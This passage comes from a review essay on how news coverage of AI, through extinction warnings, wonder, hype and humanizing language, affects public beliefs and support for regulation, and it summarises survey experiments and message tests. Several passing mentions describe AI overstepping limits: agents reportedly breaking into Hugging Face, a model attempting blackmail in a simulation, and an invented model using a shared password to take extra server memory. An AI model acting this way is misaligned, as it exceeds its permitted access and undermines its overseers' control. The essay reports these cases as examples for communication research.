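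Trippenbach and colleagues are open about wanting to mobilize the public. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to engage the public on AI risk, and the others work at Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction seriously, so they have no obvious motive to play it down. But their aim affects what they count as success. They recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". That may be good advice for a campaign, but it's poor advice for a newspaper because, as they note, such stories can lead people to overestimate how often the harm occurs.

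The experiments support only part of Trippenbach and colleagues' argument. Hoes and Gilardi also found that people consider present harms more likely than existential ones. But the headlines changed readers' beliefs and the Oxford articles raised support for a regulator, which should not have happened if readers simply dismissed extinction warnings as reminders of death. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI.

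There is also little sign that talking about jobs gets people to act. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic statement about jobs made people want politicians to intervene, but did not make them more willing to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups may explain why, since participants cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. In Jain's poll, 94 percent of voters left AI out of their top two issues, which suggests that fears about jobs and children haven't made it a priority either.

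The advice to be concrete may be sounder than the advice to avoid catastrophe. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about identifiable individual victims raised it more than those with statistics. Being concrete does not require avoiding catastrophe, because a writer could describe a future catastrophe through one person's experience.

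Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about present harms will eventually help to prevent catastrophic ones. A law prompted by concern about chatbots and suicide, for example, might require safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against larger dangers. This is almost the reverse of the distraction hypothesis, since attention to one kind of harm would lead to action on the other. They admit that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots.

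Campaigners can also put both kinds of harm in one message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a message-testing firm held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. The firm recommends a story that starts with jobs, children and privacy, then covers the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and ends with catastrophe. It reports that this story worked with both sexes and both ideologies. Focus groups are too small to show how much a message changes opinion, but a survey experiment could test the story with and without the catastrophe at the end.

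## What do wonder and hype do?

Most of the hopeful texts in these experiments changed support for regulation very little. But a hopeful text may contain wonder, optimism, hype or a mixture. Wonder is the feeling of meeting something remarkable. Optimism is a forecast that a technology will turn out well. Hype overstates what a technology can do or how soon it will do it, whether its power seems good or dangerous.

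An article can contain wonder, optimism or hype without the others. In the invented server incident, "nobody told the model where to find more memory, and it found some" may evoke wonder, but it is accurate and contains no prediction. "The company expects the model to cut its data-cleaning costs by a tenth" expresses optimism but little wonder. "Within a year, models like this will get into any server they choose" is hype if the only evidence is one badly protected password. The phrase "a path its makers had never imagined," from the article that expresses wonder, would also be hype if the engineers had already listed shared passwords as a weakness.

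### Awe and interest in science

Psychologists usually study wonder under the name of awe. In a widely used account from 2003, Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt described awe as the result of two judgments. A person perceives something as vast, in size, like a galaxy, or in its implications, like a scientific breakthrough. They also find that it doesn't fit their picture of the world, so they have to revise that picture. A machine that writes poetry could meet both conditions for someone who had assumed that only people could write it. Awe can also be unpleasant, as it may be for someone watching a tornado.

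Science communicators often try to evoke awe because they expect it to make people curious, and some evidence supports this. In *A key psychological factor helps explain how planetarium films boost interest*, Dolan (2025) reports that researchers evoked awe with immersive planetarium films and found that it increased people's interest in science.

Awe can also discourage people from learning about science. In July 2023, researchers randomly assigned 356 people, most of them Americans, to watch eight minutes of video of the first launch of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket or to read an account of it with screenshots. The video evoked more awe, and people who felt more awe tended to feel more insignificant. Those who felt insignificant tended to find the launch more thought-provoking, which was associated with wanting to learn more about science. But they also tended to have less confidence that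 they could understand science, which was associated with wanting to learn less. These opposing tendencies roughly cancelled out. The researchers randomly assigned only the format, so the links between awe and wanting to learn are correlations. They also measured what people intended to look up rather than what they learned.

A reader in awe of an AI model might want to find out how it works, or might conclude that only its makers can judge it. The second conclusion could lead one person to leave the rules to the company's experts, and another to want the government to restrain something that outsiders can't understand.

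Daniel Silva Luna and Jesse Bering argue that people learn awe through socialization, so the same material affects different audiences differently, according to SciCommBites' *Oohing and Aahing*, a summary of their 2021 paper. They think the usual account of awe in science communication is too narrow because it treats awe as an innate, universal response that reliably leads to interest in science. They interviewed 22 science communicators and found that awe served several purposes, including entertainment, curiosity, admiration and a sense of connection. These purposes can conflict. For example, a company demonstrating a chatbot may want the audience to admire it, while a science museum may want visitors to ask how it works. Silva Luna now studies how science communicators represent AI, and he discusses both the benefits and the risks of awe in the interview *Confusion or curiosity*.

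SciCommBites' *The science of awe* summarizes research on science journalism in which curiosity about science was the most important predictor of whether a reader felt awe. Articles written to evoke wonder may therefore work best on people who already like the subject.

### When exaggeration becomes hype

Nearly all science news goes beyond the evidence, because readers want to know what a finding means for the future. To distinguish hype from this ordinary prediction, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, defines hype as inappropriate exaggeration of a technology's benefits, or of the evidence for them, that hides risks or invites readers to infer more than the evidence supports.

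By this definition, hype does not have to be false or deliberate. Intemann cites a 2016 Washington Post story about a stem cell treatment for strokes, with a headline about "stunned" researchers and a patient who could walk again. The article correctly said that the trial had only 18 patients and tested only safety. But readers could easily conclude that the treatment worked, and the coverage emphasized its safety although six patients had serious adverse effects. A writer can also exaggerate by omission. Most articles about athletes who had platelet-rich plasma injections did not claim scientific evidence that the injections healed injuries, but they also did not mention that trials had found none. A reporter covering AI could do the same by describing a model's one successful run and leaving out the failures.

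Whether an exaggeration is inappropriate depends on two value judgments. The first is about the purpose of the communication. Enthusiasm may be acceptable in a grant proposal because the experts who read it can check the claims, while newspaper readers usually can't. The second is about how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, when politicians promoted hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment based on two small studies, patients with lupus faced shortages of the drug and some people overdosed.

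Intemann calls exaggerating risks "alarmism" and treats it as a separate error from hype, because its purpose is to create caution or fear rather than enthusiasm. Other scholars count it as hype. Their examples include a 1995 news story that a common type of blood pressure drug might raise the risk of a heart attack by 60 percent. The story left out that the studies covered only short-acting versions of the drug at unusually high doses, and some patients stopped taking their medication. The broader definition has an advantage for AI, because the same overstatement of a model's power can make it seem promising or threatening.

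Sociologists of technology use a third definition of hype. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) define it as requiring both grandiose language and a rise in media attention. They studied 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published in the year to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. More articles described AI as falling short of earlier promises than used grandiose language, which was rare. AI coverage had also declined since 2019, so the period did not meet this definition of hype.

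These definitions make hype hard to measure. Some researchers compare how often articles mention benefits and risks, but Intemann points out that an article may reasonably devote more space to benefits if the risks are smaller or less likely. A cheerful tone is therefore not evidence of hype, and a balanced article can still overstate what a system can do.

### How exaggeration gets into the news

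Reporters don't introduce all the exaggeration. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. The study compared them with the journal articles behind them and with 668 related news stories. A press release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article in giving advice, presenting a correlation as a cause, or applying animal research to people.

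Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis in a paper with the same title, using 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows the percentages that were exaggerated:

| Type of claim and year of release | Press releases | News based on exaggerated releases | News based on other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice, 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
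| Causes, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Causes, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal research, 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animal research, 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

For causal claims in 2011, about 81% of news was exaggerated when the press release was, compared with about 18% when it wasn't. Exaggerated news was therefore about four and a half times as likely after an exaggerated release, a large difference. Sumner and colleagues calculated that the odds were 20 times higher. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so they were about 0.81/0.19 = 4.3 for exaggerated releases and 0.18/0.82 = 0.22 for the others.

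In the later study, the link was about as strong as before for causal claims and remained strong for animal research, but it disappeared for advice. Bratton and colleagues think this was partly because of how exaggerated advice was defined. If research linked chocolate to better health and a press officer sensibly warned against eating too much, the warning would count as exaggerated advice.

Exaggeration also did little to attract coverage. In 2011, 57 percent of the releases that exaggerated causes led to at least one news story, compared with 50 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the later study, the figures were 57 and 56 percent. However, Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which reporters were 1.5 times more likely to cover exaggerated releases.

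These studies don't prove that press releases cause the exaggeration in the news. An unusually exciting result might tempt a press officer and a reporter to exaggerate independently. But reporters often work from press releases, so they plausibly copy much of the exaggeration from them. Press officers can probably reduce it too. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found fewer exaggerated claims about causes after the earlier research, although other changes could explain the decline.

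The problem may be worse for AI. A company that announces a new model is usually selling it, and there may be no peer-reviewed article for a reporter to check. Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* includes criticism that industry sources tend to lead AI coverage and that reporters often accept claims about what the technology can do.

Vicsek and colleagues found a strong link between sources and tone. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, including university researchers who had developed it, 71 percent were mainly positive, compared with 12 percent of those that quoted nobody with a stake. The sources may not have caused this difference, because reporters may choose sources to suit the story they have in mind. Some reporters also supplied the criticism themselves. In The New York Times, 38 percent of the articles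 that quoted only people with a stake were mainly negative, compared with 7 percent in The Wall Street Journal.

### Can fear be a form of promotion?

Some critics argue that alarming coverage can be hype too. A developer says that its new model is so capable that it may be dangerous, and reporters repeat this as a warning. Investors and customers take the warning as a sign that the model is extraordinarily powerful, and the developer seems responsible for giving it. The article sounds critical, but its central claim comes from the company that sells the model. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype in this way. *Nature* similarly complained that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages investment.

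Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars who work on AI and its future. All of them thought that stories about AI were unhelpfully divided between threats and miracle solutions. In almost every case, they blamed the news media, science fiction writers or large technology companies that wanted attention. The interviews show that this view was common among scholars in 2020, but the researchers did not examine the stories themselves.

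In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, articles that relied on developers alone were mostly positive, and only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity. This suggests that developers did not routinely use fear as promotion. However, the sample ends almost a year before AI executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so it is weak evidence about coverage since then.

The main reply is that a warning can be accurate even if the person giving it profits from it. The people who build a system may also be the first to learn that it is dangerous. Companies often have more to gain by denying a danger, as in one of Intemann's cases. In 1998, the biologist Patricia Hunt discovered that bisphenol A, a chemical in plastic, had damaged the eggs of laboratory mice. She warned the public although the evidence about people was limited, and the plastics industry called her warning alarmist.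 Intemann argues that limited evidence may be enough to justify a warning when the possible victims are babies who drink from plastic bottles.

The same reasoning could justify publishing an early warning about AI, as long as the reporter explains how limited the evidence is. It would not justify presenting a shared password as a daring escape. People who accept the same facts may still disagree about whether an article is alarmist if they disagree about how harmful a false alarm would be.

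Knowing who benefits from a warning isn't enough to tell whether it is exaggerated. For the server incident, the most useful evidence would be an independent test of whether the model does the same thing again, how often, and with what instructions. Researchers could also check the computer's logs to see whether an engineer had told the model to get more memory by any available means. To find out where any exaggeration began, they could compare the logs, the company's announcement and the news stories, much as Sumner and colleagues compared journal articles, press releases and news.

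The company's own behavior is weaker evidence. If its managers believe the model is dangerous, they should be willing to delay its release or let outsiders inspect it, even at a cost. But a limited release can also make a product more desirable, so an expensive safety measure that customers never see would be more convincing.

### What is known about AI

Few experiments isolate the effects of wonder or hype about AI. The closest research is about whether people trust AI, want to use it, or believe those who report on it.

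Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are generally more willing to use it. Most people they surveyed expected the opposite, as did all 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company. Awe seems to explain the result, since people who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical when it did something that seems to require human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny. For tasks that did not seem to require such qualities, people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it.

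People who found AI magical also tended to consider it less capable and less ethical, and to fear it more. The affect heuristic would predict the opposite. So awe need not reduce support for regulation, since a person can be eager to use AI and still fear it. But knowledge of AI was not randomly assigned, so other differences between people who know more and less about it may explain part of the pattern.

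News about an AI advance does not necessarily excite people more than other science news. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025), 1,491 American adults read three short texts, on language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI and half about other science. Readers trusted the AI advances less, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating. For medicine, lower excitement about AI statistically accounted for about half the gap. For language, fear was the most important measured factor.

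The size of these gaps probably depends a lot on the choice of texts. In medicine, both groups read about cancer, one about an AI system that detects it and the other about a possible new treatment. In dating, one group read about romantic relationships with chatbots and the other about the brain chemistry of love. A reader could distrust a chatbot partner without distrusting AI in general, so the medical comparison is the most informative.

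*The hype effect* tested exaggeration directly by showing 622 people in the United States one of ten videos about self-driving cars or finance. The videos varied in how much they exaggerated, whether the outcome was good or bad, and who had produced them. Exaggeration had little direct effect on how credible people found scientists. More anxious viewers found scientists, journalists and news sources less credible, much as readers of the fearful article in the Oxford experiment did. But with only about 62 people per video, the experiment could easily have missed small effects.

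No experiment found so far, including those from 2025 and 2026, varies wonder or hype about AI and then measures support for regulation. Experiments with positive articles are not a substitute. For example, Brodeur and colleagues' positive paragraph described energy savings, which could change a reader's opinion without evoking wonder.

A researcher could test wonder and hype separately with four versions of the server story. Two would express wonder and two would use plain language. In each pair, one version would accurately describe what the model did, and the other would claim that it could get into any server. Comparing readers of the two accurate versions would show whether wonder affects their views on regulation, and comparing readers of the two plain versions would show whether exaggeration does. Hype might increase support for regulation even when the writer is delighted with the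 technology, because a reader who believes that a model can get into any server has a reason to want rules for it.

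## Does humanizing a model change what readers believe about it?

A writer can also make a model seem more capable by describing it as a person, as the humanizing article about the server does, without exaggerating any result. Critics worry that such descriptions lead readers to believe the system has a mind, and then to trust it too much, fear it or blame it for its makers' choices. Researchers have mostly tested the parts of this argument separately.

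In the experiments so far, describing the same facts in humanizing words made little or no difference to readers' opinions of AI. People did attribute more of a mind to AI after watching a video that described chatbots as understanding and caring about their users, but they did not trust AI more.

### An early test of trust

In 2024, Inie and colleagues published what they believed was the first study of how humanizing descriptions of AI products affect trust. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advisers and two drones, and wrote a humanizing and a plain sales pitch for each product. For each pair, participants saw the humanizing pitch for one product, chosen at random, and the plain pitch for the other. The 954 participants chose the product they would trust more for their own use, the one they thought would serve its users better, or both.

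When choosing for their own use, participants picked the humanized product 2,544 times (51 percent) and the plain one 2,441 times (49 percent), a difference that chance could easily produce. The results varied somewhat by product. People leaned toward the humanizing pitches for recommendation systems and personal assistants in both rounds of the study, even though the researchers had switched the type of humanizing language between rounds, so the product probably mattered more than the particular words.

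Participants had to choose one product from each pair, even if they trusted neither. Some said they picked whichever would do less damage if it failed. Humanizing language did not give products a general advantage over their rivals, but the study cannot show how much people trusted any of them.

### Five packets of reading

Hou and colleagues tested a wider range of beliefs between January and May 2026. They recruited Americans with no background in computer science and randomly assigned them to read one of five packets. Each packet had seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles:

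- a humanizing packet about large language models;
- a plain version of the same packet;
- a humanizing packet about recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch;
- a plain version of that packet;
- a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks, including a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and research in which a model attempted blackmail in a simulation.

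The researchers edited the first four packets by swapping verbs associated with people for more mechanical ones, or the reverse, and by presenting the system either as acting on its own or as a tool someone uses. In the humanizing packet, for example, ChatGPT "can compose essays", while in the plain one it "can be used to generate essays".

The two versions of one headline differ in enthusiasm as well as in humanizing language. In the humanizing version, the models can do "jaw-dropping things", while in the plain one, people use them to produce "impressive outputs". If the extra enthusiasm influenced readers, it probably made the humanizing language seem more effective than it was.

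Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, AI replacing human workers, the effectiveness of safety testing, and whether AI is good or bad for society. None of the questions were about regulation. The researchers removed people who got more than two of nine reading questions wrong, which left 815 participants, and compared thirteen outcomes.

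People who read the humanizing packet about language models and people who read the plain one both became 0.13 points more positive about AI's effect on society, so the estimated effect of the humanizing language is zero. The first group was 0.36 points more positive than the second both before and after reading. Without the questions before reading, that gap might have looked like an effect of the humanizing language.

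Chance could have caused the gap at the start. The reading test may also have contributed, because it removed 38 of the 200 people who read the plain packet but only 25 of the 200 who read the humanizing one.

### Evidence that an effect is absent

A non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data.

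Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80 percent of the time, and it lands heads five times in ten tosses. A fair coin would do this about 24.6 percent of the time, and the weighted one 2.6 percent of the time. The result is therefore about nine times as likely with the fair coin, which is a Bayes factor of about 9 in its favor. Seven heads would favor the weighted coin by a factor of only 1.7, which is not enough to decide between them.

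In their experiment, Hou and colleagues compare the hypothesis that humanizing language has no effect with the hypothesis that it has some effect. They count a Bayes factor above 3 in favor of either hypothesis as moderate evidence, a factor above 10 as strong evidence, and anything below 3 as inconclusive.

When they pooled the packets on language models and recommendation systems, twelve of the thirteen outcomes favored no effect, with factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The exception was whether AI will be at least as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years, for which the evidence was inconclusive. The outcomes overlap a little, since one of them is an average of six others. (The paper's title changed between versions, and some machine-written summaries report an effect of humanizing language that the current version does not find.)

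These factors depend on an assumption about how large the effect would be if it existed. Hou and colleagues treated one-eighth of each scale as a small but meaningful effect and assumed that real effects would typically be about that size. That is large compared with earlier experiments, in which alarming texts changed support for regulation by roughly half that or less. When researchers assume a large effect, a tiny difference between the groups is stronger evidence for no effect, because a large effect would probably have produced a bigger difference.

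They also halved the expected effect size and repeated the calculation separately for each technology. The number of outcomes with moderate evidence for no effect fell from seven to two for language models, and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The remaining outcomes became inconclusive, and none favored an effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large immediate effect and weaker evidence against a small one.

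For some outcomes, even a small effect looks unlikely. For people's views of AI's social impact, the published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the pooled effect of roughly −0.1 to +0.1 points, which is at most about 3 percent of the scale's range in either direction.

Participants spent an average of 38 minutes on the task, including the surveys. About 89 percent had used a chatbot before, and most had presumably read or heard people describe AI in human terms for years. Half an hour with a plain text may do little to change beliefs formed over those years.

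Hou and colleagues also did not ask whether participants thought AI has intentions, memories or feelings. The humanizing packets might have strengthened those beliefs without changing the opinions the study measured, or they might have changed neither.

### What the Doomsday packet changed

Hou and colleagues included the Doomsday packet to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, and it did. Participants came to view AI's social impact more negatively (Bayes factor about 147,000) and became less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor 37).

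However, they compared participants' answers only with the same people's earlier answers, not with a control group's. Some of the questions also changed. Before reading, for example, participants rated how much they agreed that people may become too reliant on AI. Afterwards, they rated different statements, including one that people may be unable to turn off advanced AI. Someone could agree less with the later statements simply because they are more extreme.

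This does not undermine the comparison between humanizing and plain packets, because both groups answered the same questions at the same stages. It does make the change in a single group hard to interpret. The four other packets can serve as a rough control group. The table shows the average change on three outcomes, each measured on a scale with a range of four points:

| Packet | Positive view of AI's social impact | Confidence in safety testing | Agreement that humans may lose control |
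|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, humanizing | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, humanizing | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

The result for social impact holds up clearly under this check. The question was the same before and after, and people who read the Doomsday packet ended up about 0.5 points (an eighth of the scale) more negative than if they had changed like the others. By the same comparison, the effect on confidence in safety testing is also about 0.5 points.

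For loss of control, comparing the groups leads to a different conclusion from the paper's. Agreement fell in all five groups, probably because the later statements were more extreme. The fall in the Doomsday group was small and looks inconclusive when measured against zero, which is how the paper classifies it. But it was about 0.4 points smaller, on average, than the fall in the other groups. The Doomsday articles apparently did make people more worried about losing control of AI, and the change of questions hid this effect.

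Among the four other groups, agreement about loss of control fell about twice as much after packets on recommendation systems as after packets on language models, whether or not the packets described the technology in human terms. The articles on language models said that nobody fully understands how these systems work, and mentioned a researcher trying to stop a future superintelligence from "going rogue". The subject of the articles seems to have mattered more than the wording.

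In a separate task, participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, and a language model counted the humanizing phrases they used. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that people used more of these phrases after reading the Doomsday packet, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, which is inconclusive under the thresholds in the paper's appendix. The appendix tables also omit the Bayes factors for this task. People described a different picture the second time, so even a clear increase might have come from the change of picture.

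The evidence that humanizing articles lead readers to use humanizing language themselves is also weak. When both technologies were pooled, the Bayes factor was 2.9 in favor of no difference between the humanizing and plain packets, just short of moderate evidence. For language models alone it was 18, which is strong evidence that the humanizing packet did not make people's own descriptions more humanizing. The result for recommendation systems was inconclusive.

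### Telling people that a model cares

Writers can do much more to humanize a model than change the verbs they use to describe it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI watched one of three short videos or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word, another presented them as tools and gave advice on using them, and the third presented them as companions.

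All participants then rated language models from 1 to 7 on 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. The average was 2.76 among those who watched the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups, a difference of 6 percent of the scale's range. The companion group's ratings were higher for both thinking and feeling, but not for bodily states such as tiredness.

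Even after watching the companion video, few people seem to have believed that language models have much emotional capacity. On a scale where 1 meant "not at all capable", the average rating for emotional capacities was 2.15, compared with 1.62 in the other groups. The average for cognitive capacities was 5.00.

The companion video differed from the other two in its claims as well as its wording. Viewers heard that a language model can show empathy, and that talking to one is like talking to a close friend who cares about them. The video ended by calling these systems "social and intelligent beings". It showed the model as a robot figure, while the other videos showed a box labeled "LLM". The experiment therefore shows the effect of telling people that AI has a mind, which is different from telling them that it "learns" or "decides".

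Some participants may also have repeated what they had just heard, since the instructions told them to base their ratings on their prior experience and "what you learned in the video". However, the difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers seem to have inferred other capacities too.

Trust was lowest after the companion video, at 4.31 on a seven-point scale, and highest after the tool video, at 4.77, with the other two groups in between. This is the opposite of what we would expect if mind attribution leads people to trust AI too much. People may have thought that a friendlier system was less likely to give reliable answers, or the tool video may have convinced them that the technology was useful.

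The machine video, which explained how the technology works, did not make people attribute less of a mind to the models either. Its viewers rated the models' mental capacities about as highly as people who watched no video. Replacing "the model thinks" with an explanation of word prediction may make an article more accurate without changing what readers believe about machine minds.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and again found that the companion video increased mind attribution. This time, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves.

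People gave the same answer as Theta about 75 percent of the time, and the videos made no clear difference overall. The rate was 76.6 percent after the companion video and 75.8 percent without a video. But people who had watched the machine video agreed with 57 percent of Theta's self-contradictory answers, compared with 62 percent for participants as a whole.

A few minutes of using Theta also seem to have weakened the effect of the companion video. Among people who had watched the video, those who rated the models' cognitive capacities before using Theta gave an average of 5.83, compared with 5.41 for those who rated them afterwards. Theta was unreliable, and a system that answered well might not have weakened the effect in the same way.

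### Warm words, precise words and a chatbot called Kai

Descriptions that emphasize that a system is a machine can also be favorable. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, compared human-like and machine-like descriptions in two experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read a news article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article stressed either the benefits or the risks of AI. In both cases, it described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way.

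After the risk article, the machine-like description raised trust in AI by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, and the human-like one raised it by 0.28. The smaller increase was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. The published results do not include a direct comparison of the two descriptions, and the 0.20-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. If the gap is real, it fits the idea that people want precision more than warmth from a source of medical information.

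Neither description raised trust after the progress article. The published regression gives these averages for someone with a typical score for experience with AI and attitudes toward it, relative to the risk article with no added description:

| Article | No added description | Human-like | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Progress | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

Trust was clearly lower in only one of the six groups, the people who read about risks and saw no added description. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that the descriptions reassured readers who had just read about the risks, and were redundant for those who had read about the benefits. That is plausible, since "precise" and "empathetic" are both praise. For the same reason, the experiment may show only that people trust a system more after a writer praises it, and it does not show that humanizing a system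 makes people trust it.

The table also shows that the progress article raised trust only when it had no added description. Silva Luna and colleagues tested whether fear or hope explained this increase, and neither did. The experiment was probably too small to detect weak effects of this kind, but it does not support the view that emotion is the main reason framing changes trust.

Their second experiment varied a chatbot's design rather than its description. After reading an article about AI and labor shortages that emphasized either progress or risk, 868 people discussed brain–computer interfaces with a real chatbot. Half used a version called Kai, which had a human portrait and wrote warmly, while the rest used one called InfoBot, which had a picture of a computer chip and wrote concisely.

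People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai than with InfoBot, by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. They did not trust Kai more, find it more credible or useful, or express more interest in using it. The two versions differed in name, picture and style, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the difference in connection.

Fear did play a part this time, but a very small one. People were less afraid after the progress article than after the risk article, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more. The difference in fear accounted for a difference of about 0.05 points in trust, less than 1 percent of the scale. The articles' overall effect on trust was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers did not randomly assign fear, so its link with trust is only a correlation.

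A much smaller study, Xu and Jiang's *The effects of anthropomorphic framing on senior news consumers' attitudes* (2025), did find that human-like descriptions make people more favorable to AI. In it, 37 older adults watched short news videos about health AI. More positive attitudes went with a greater willingness to use the AI. Participants also felt psychologically closer to the AI when the news described it as human-like, which seemed to explain the effect. But each participant saw both human-like and machine-like videos, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing. The small sample also makes the results imprecise, and older viewers of health news may respond differently from other audiences.

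### Why the results differ

The results of these experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments changed different things. Hou et al. and Inie et al. changed the words and tried to keep the facts the same. The companion video made new claims about what language models can do, and Kai gave people a different experience from InfoBot. A person can reject the claim that a chatbot cares about them and still find it pleasant company.

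The experiments also measured different beliefs. Viewers attributed more of a mind to AI after the companion video, but nobody has shown that doing so makes people think AI is more dangerous or better for society. The evidence on trust is mixed, and the companion video results give some reason to doubt that people rely on AI more when they see more of a mind in it. Critics may be right that humanizing language misleads people about what AI is, even if it has little effect on the other opinions those critics worry about.

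The companion video was also more extreme than most news. In their sample of articles about language models, Nguyen and Wischnewski found none that attributed feelings to the models. Since a video that said outright that AI has empathy raised mind attribution by only 6 percent of the scale, an article that says a model "learned" something will probably raise it by less. An advertisement for a companion app may resemble the video more than a newspaper article does.

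The humanizing article about the server contains both kinds of language. "Went looking for more room" is a lively way to say the model searched for memory, and replacing it would probably change few opinions. "Got tired of its cramped quarters" attributes a feeling to the model, and "decided that nobody would mind" implies that it considered other people's wishes before it acted. Readers who take those phrases literally will form a new belief about the model that may be false. An editor who wants to avoid misleading them should worry more about these two phrases than about every verb that could also describe a person.

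## Does humanizing a model change support for regulation?

Very few researchers have directly tested whether humanizing a model changes support for regulation. No experiment found so far gives people the same AI news story in both humanizing and plain language and then asks what the law should be. The closest test is a set of four experiments that described an invented AI as independent, as having feelings, as both or as neither, and then asked about bans on advanced AI. Describing the AI as independent never had a clear effect on support for bans. Describing it as having feelings raised support in one experiment, lowered it in another and made no difference in the largest. Other studies cover only part of the possible link between humanizing language and support for regulation, such as whom readers blame.

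Theory doesn't point to one answer either. Suppose readers take the humanizing article about the server literally and believe that the model got tired of its cramped quarters. They could react in several ways:

- They may find the model more dangerous. A program that runs a job on the wrong server has malfunctioned, but one that wants more room may want other things too. These readers would favor safety tests, pauses or bans.
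- They may trust the model more, because boredom is familiar and rather endearing. They would then see less need for rules.
- They may blame the company less. If the model decided to use the password, the engineers who left it in a shared file seem less at fault. These readers would be less eager to make companies pay for damage, though they might still want restrictions on the model.

A reader could have more than one of these reactions. A survey with a single question about "regulation" might then show no effect, because increased support for bans could offset reduced support for corporate liability.

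### Giving an AI a will or feelings

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) told 2,702 American adults about Corion, an invented office assistant that does calculations and looks up information. Some read that Corion was autonomous and that, when a breeze cooled the room, it turned itself on and gave up its calculations to read about wind. Others read that Corion was sentient and felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Comparison groups read that Corion lacked these abilities.

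Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how harmful AI is likely to be and how much they supported banning several advanced forms of it. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Those for the last two experiments are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Corion described as | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
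| 1 | 254 | Autonomous | +0.28 | No clear effect |
| 2 | 256 | Sentient | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomous | +0.24 | No clear effect |
| 3 | 741 | Sentient | No clear effect | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomous | +0.11 | No clear effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentient | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Describing AI as autonomous made readers see it as more harmful in every experiment, as the threat prediction implies, but it did not increase their support for bans. The fourth experiment was large enough that an effect on support much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely.

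The results for sentience are harder to interpret. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that public attitudes may have changed after ChatGPT appeared, or that people in the second experiment assumed a sentient Corion was also autonomous. Those participants rated it 37 points more autonomous on a 100-point scale. But that assumption can't easily explain their support for bans, because describing Corion as autonomous did not clearly raise support for bans in any experiment. Weighted by sample size, the three effects of sentience on support for bans average about zero, so chance may explain much of the variation between them.

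Sentience also did more than autonomy to make Corion seem to have a mind, but only autonomy consistently made AI seem more harmful. People apparently worry more about what an AI might do on its own than about whether it has feelings.

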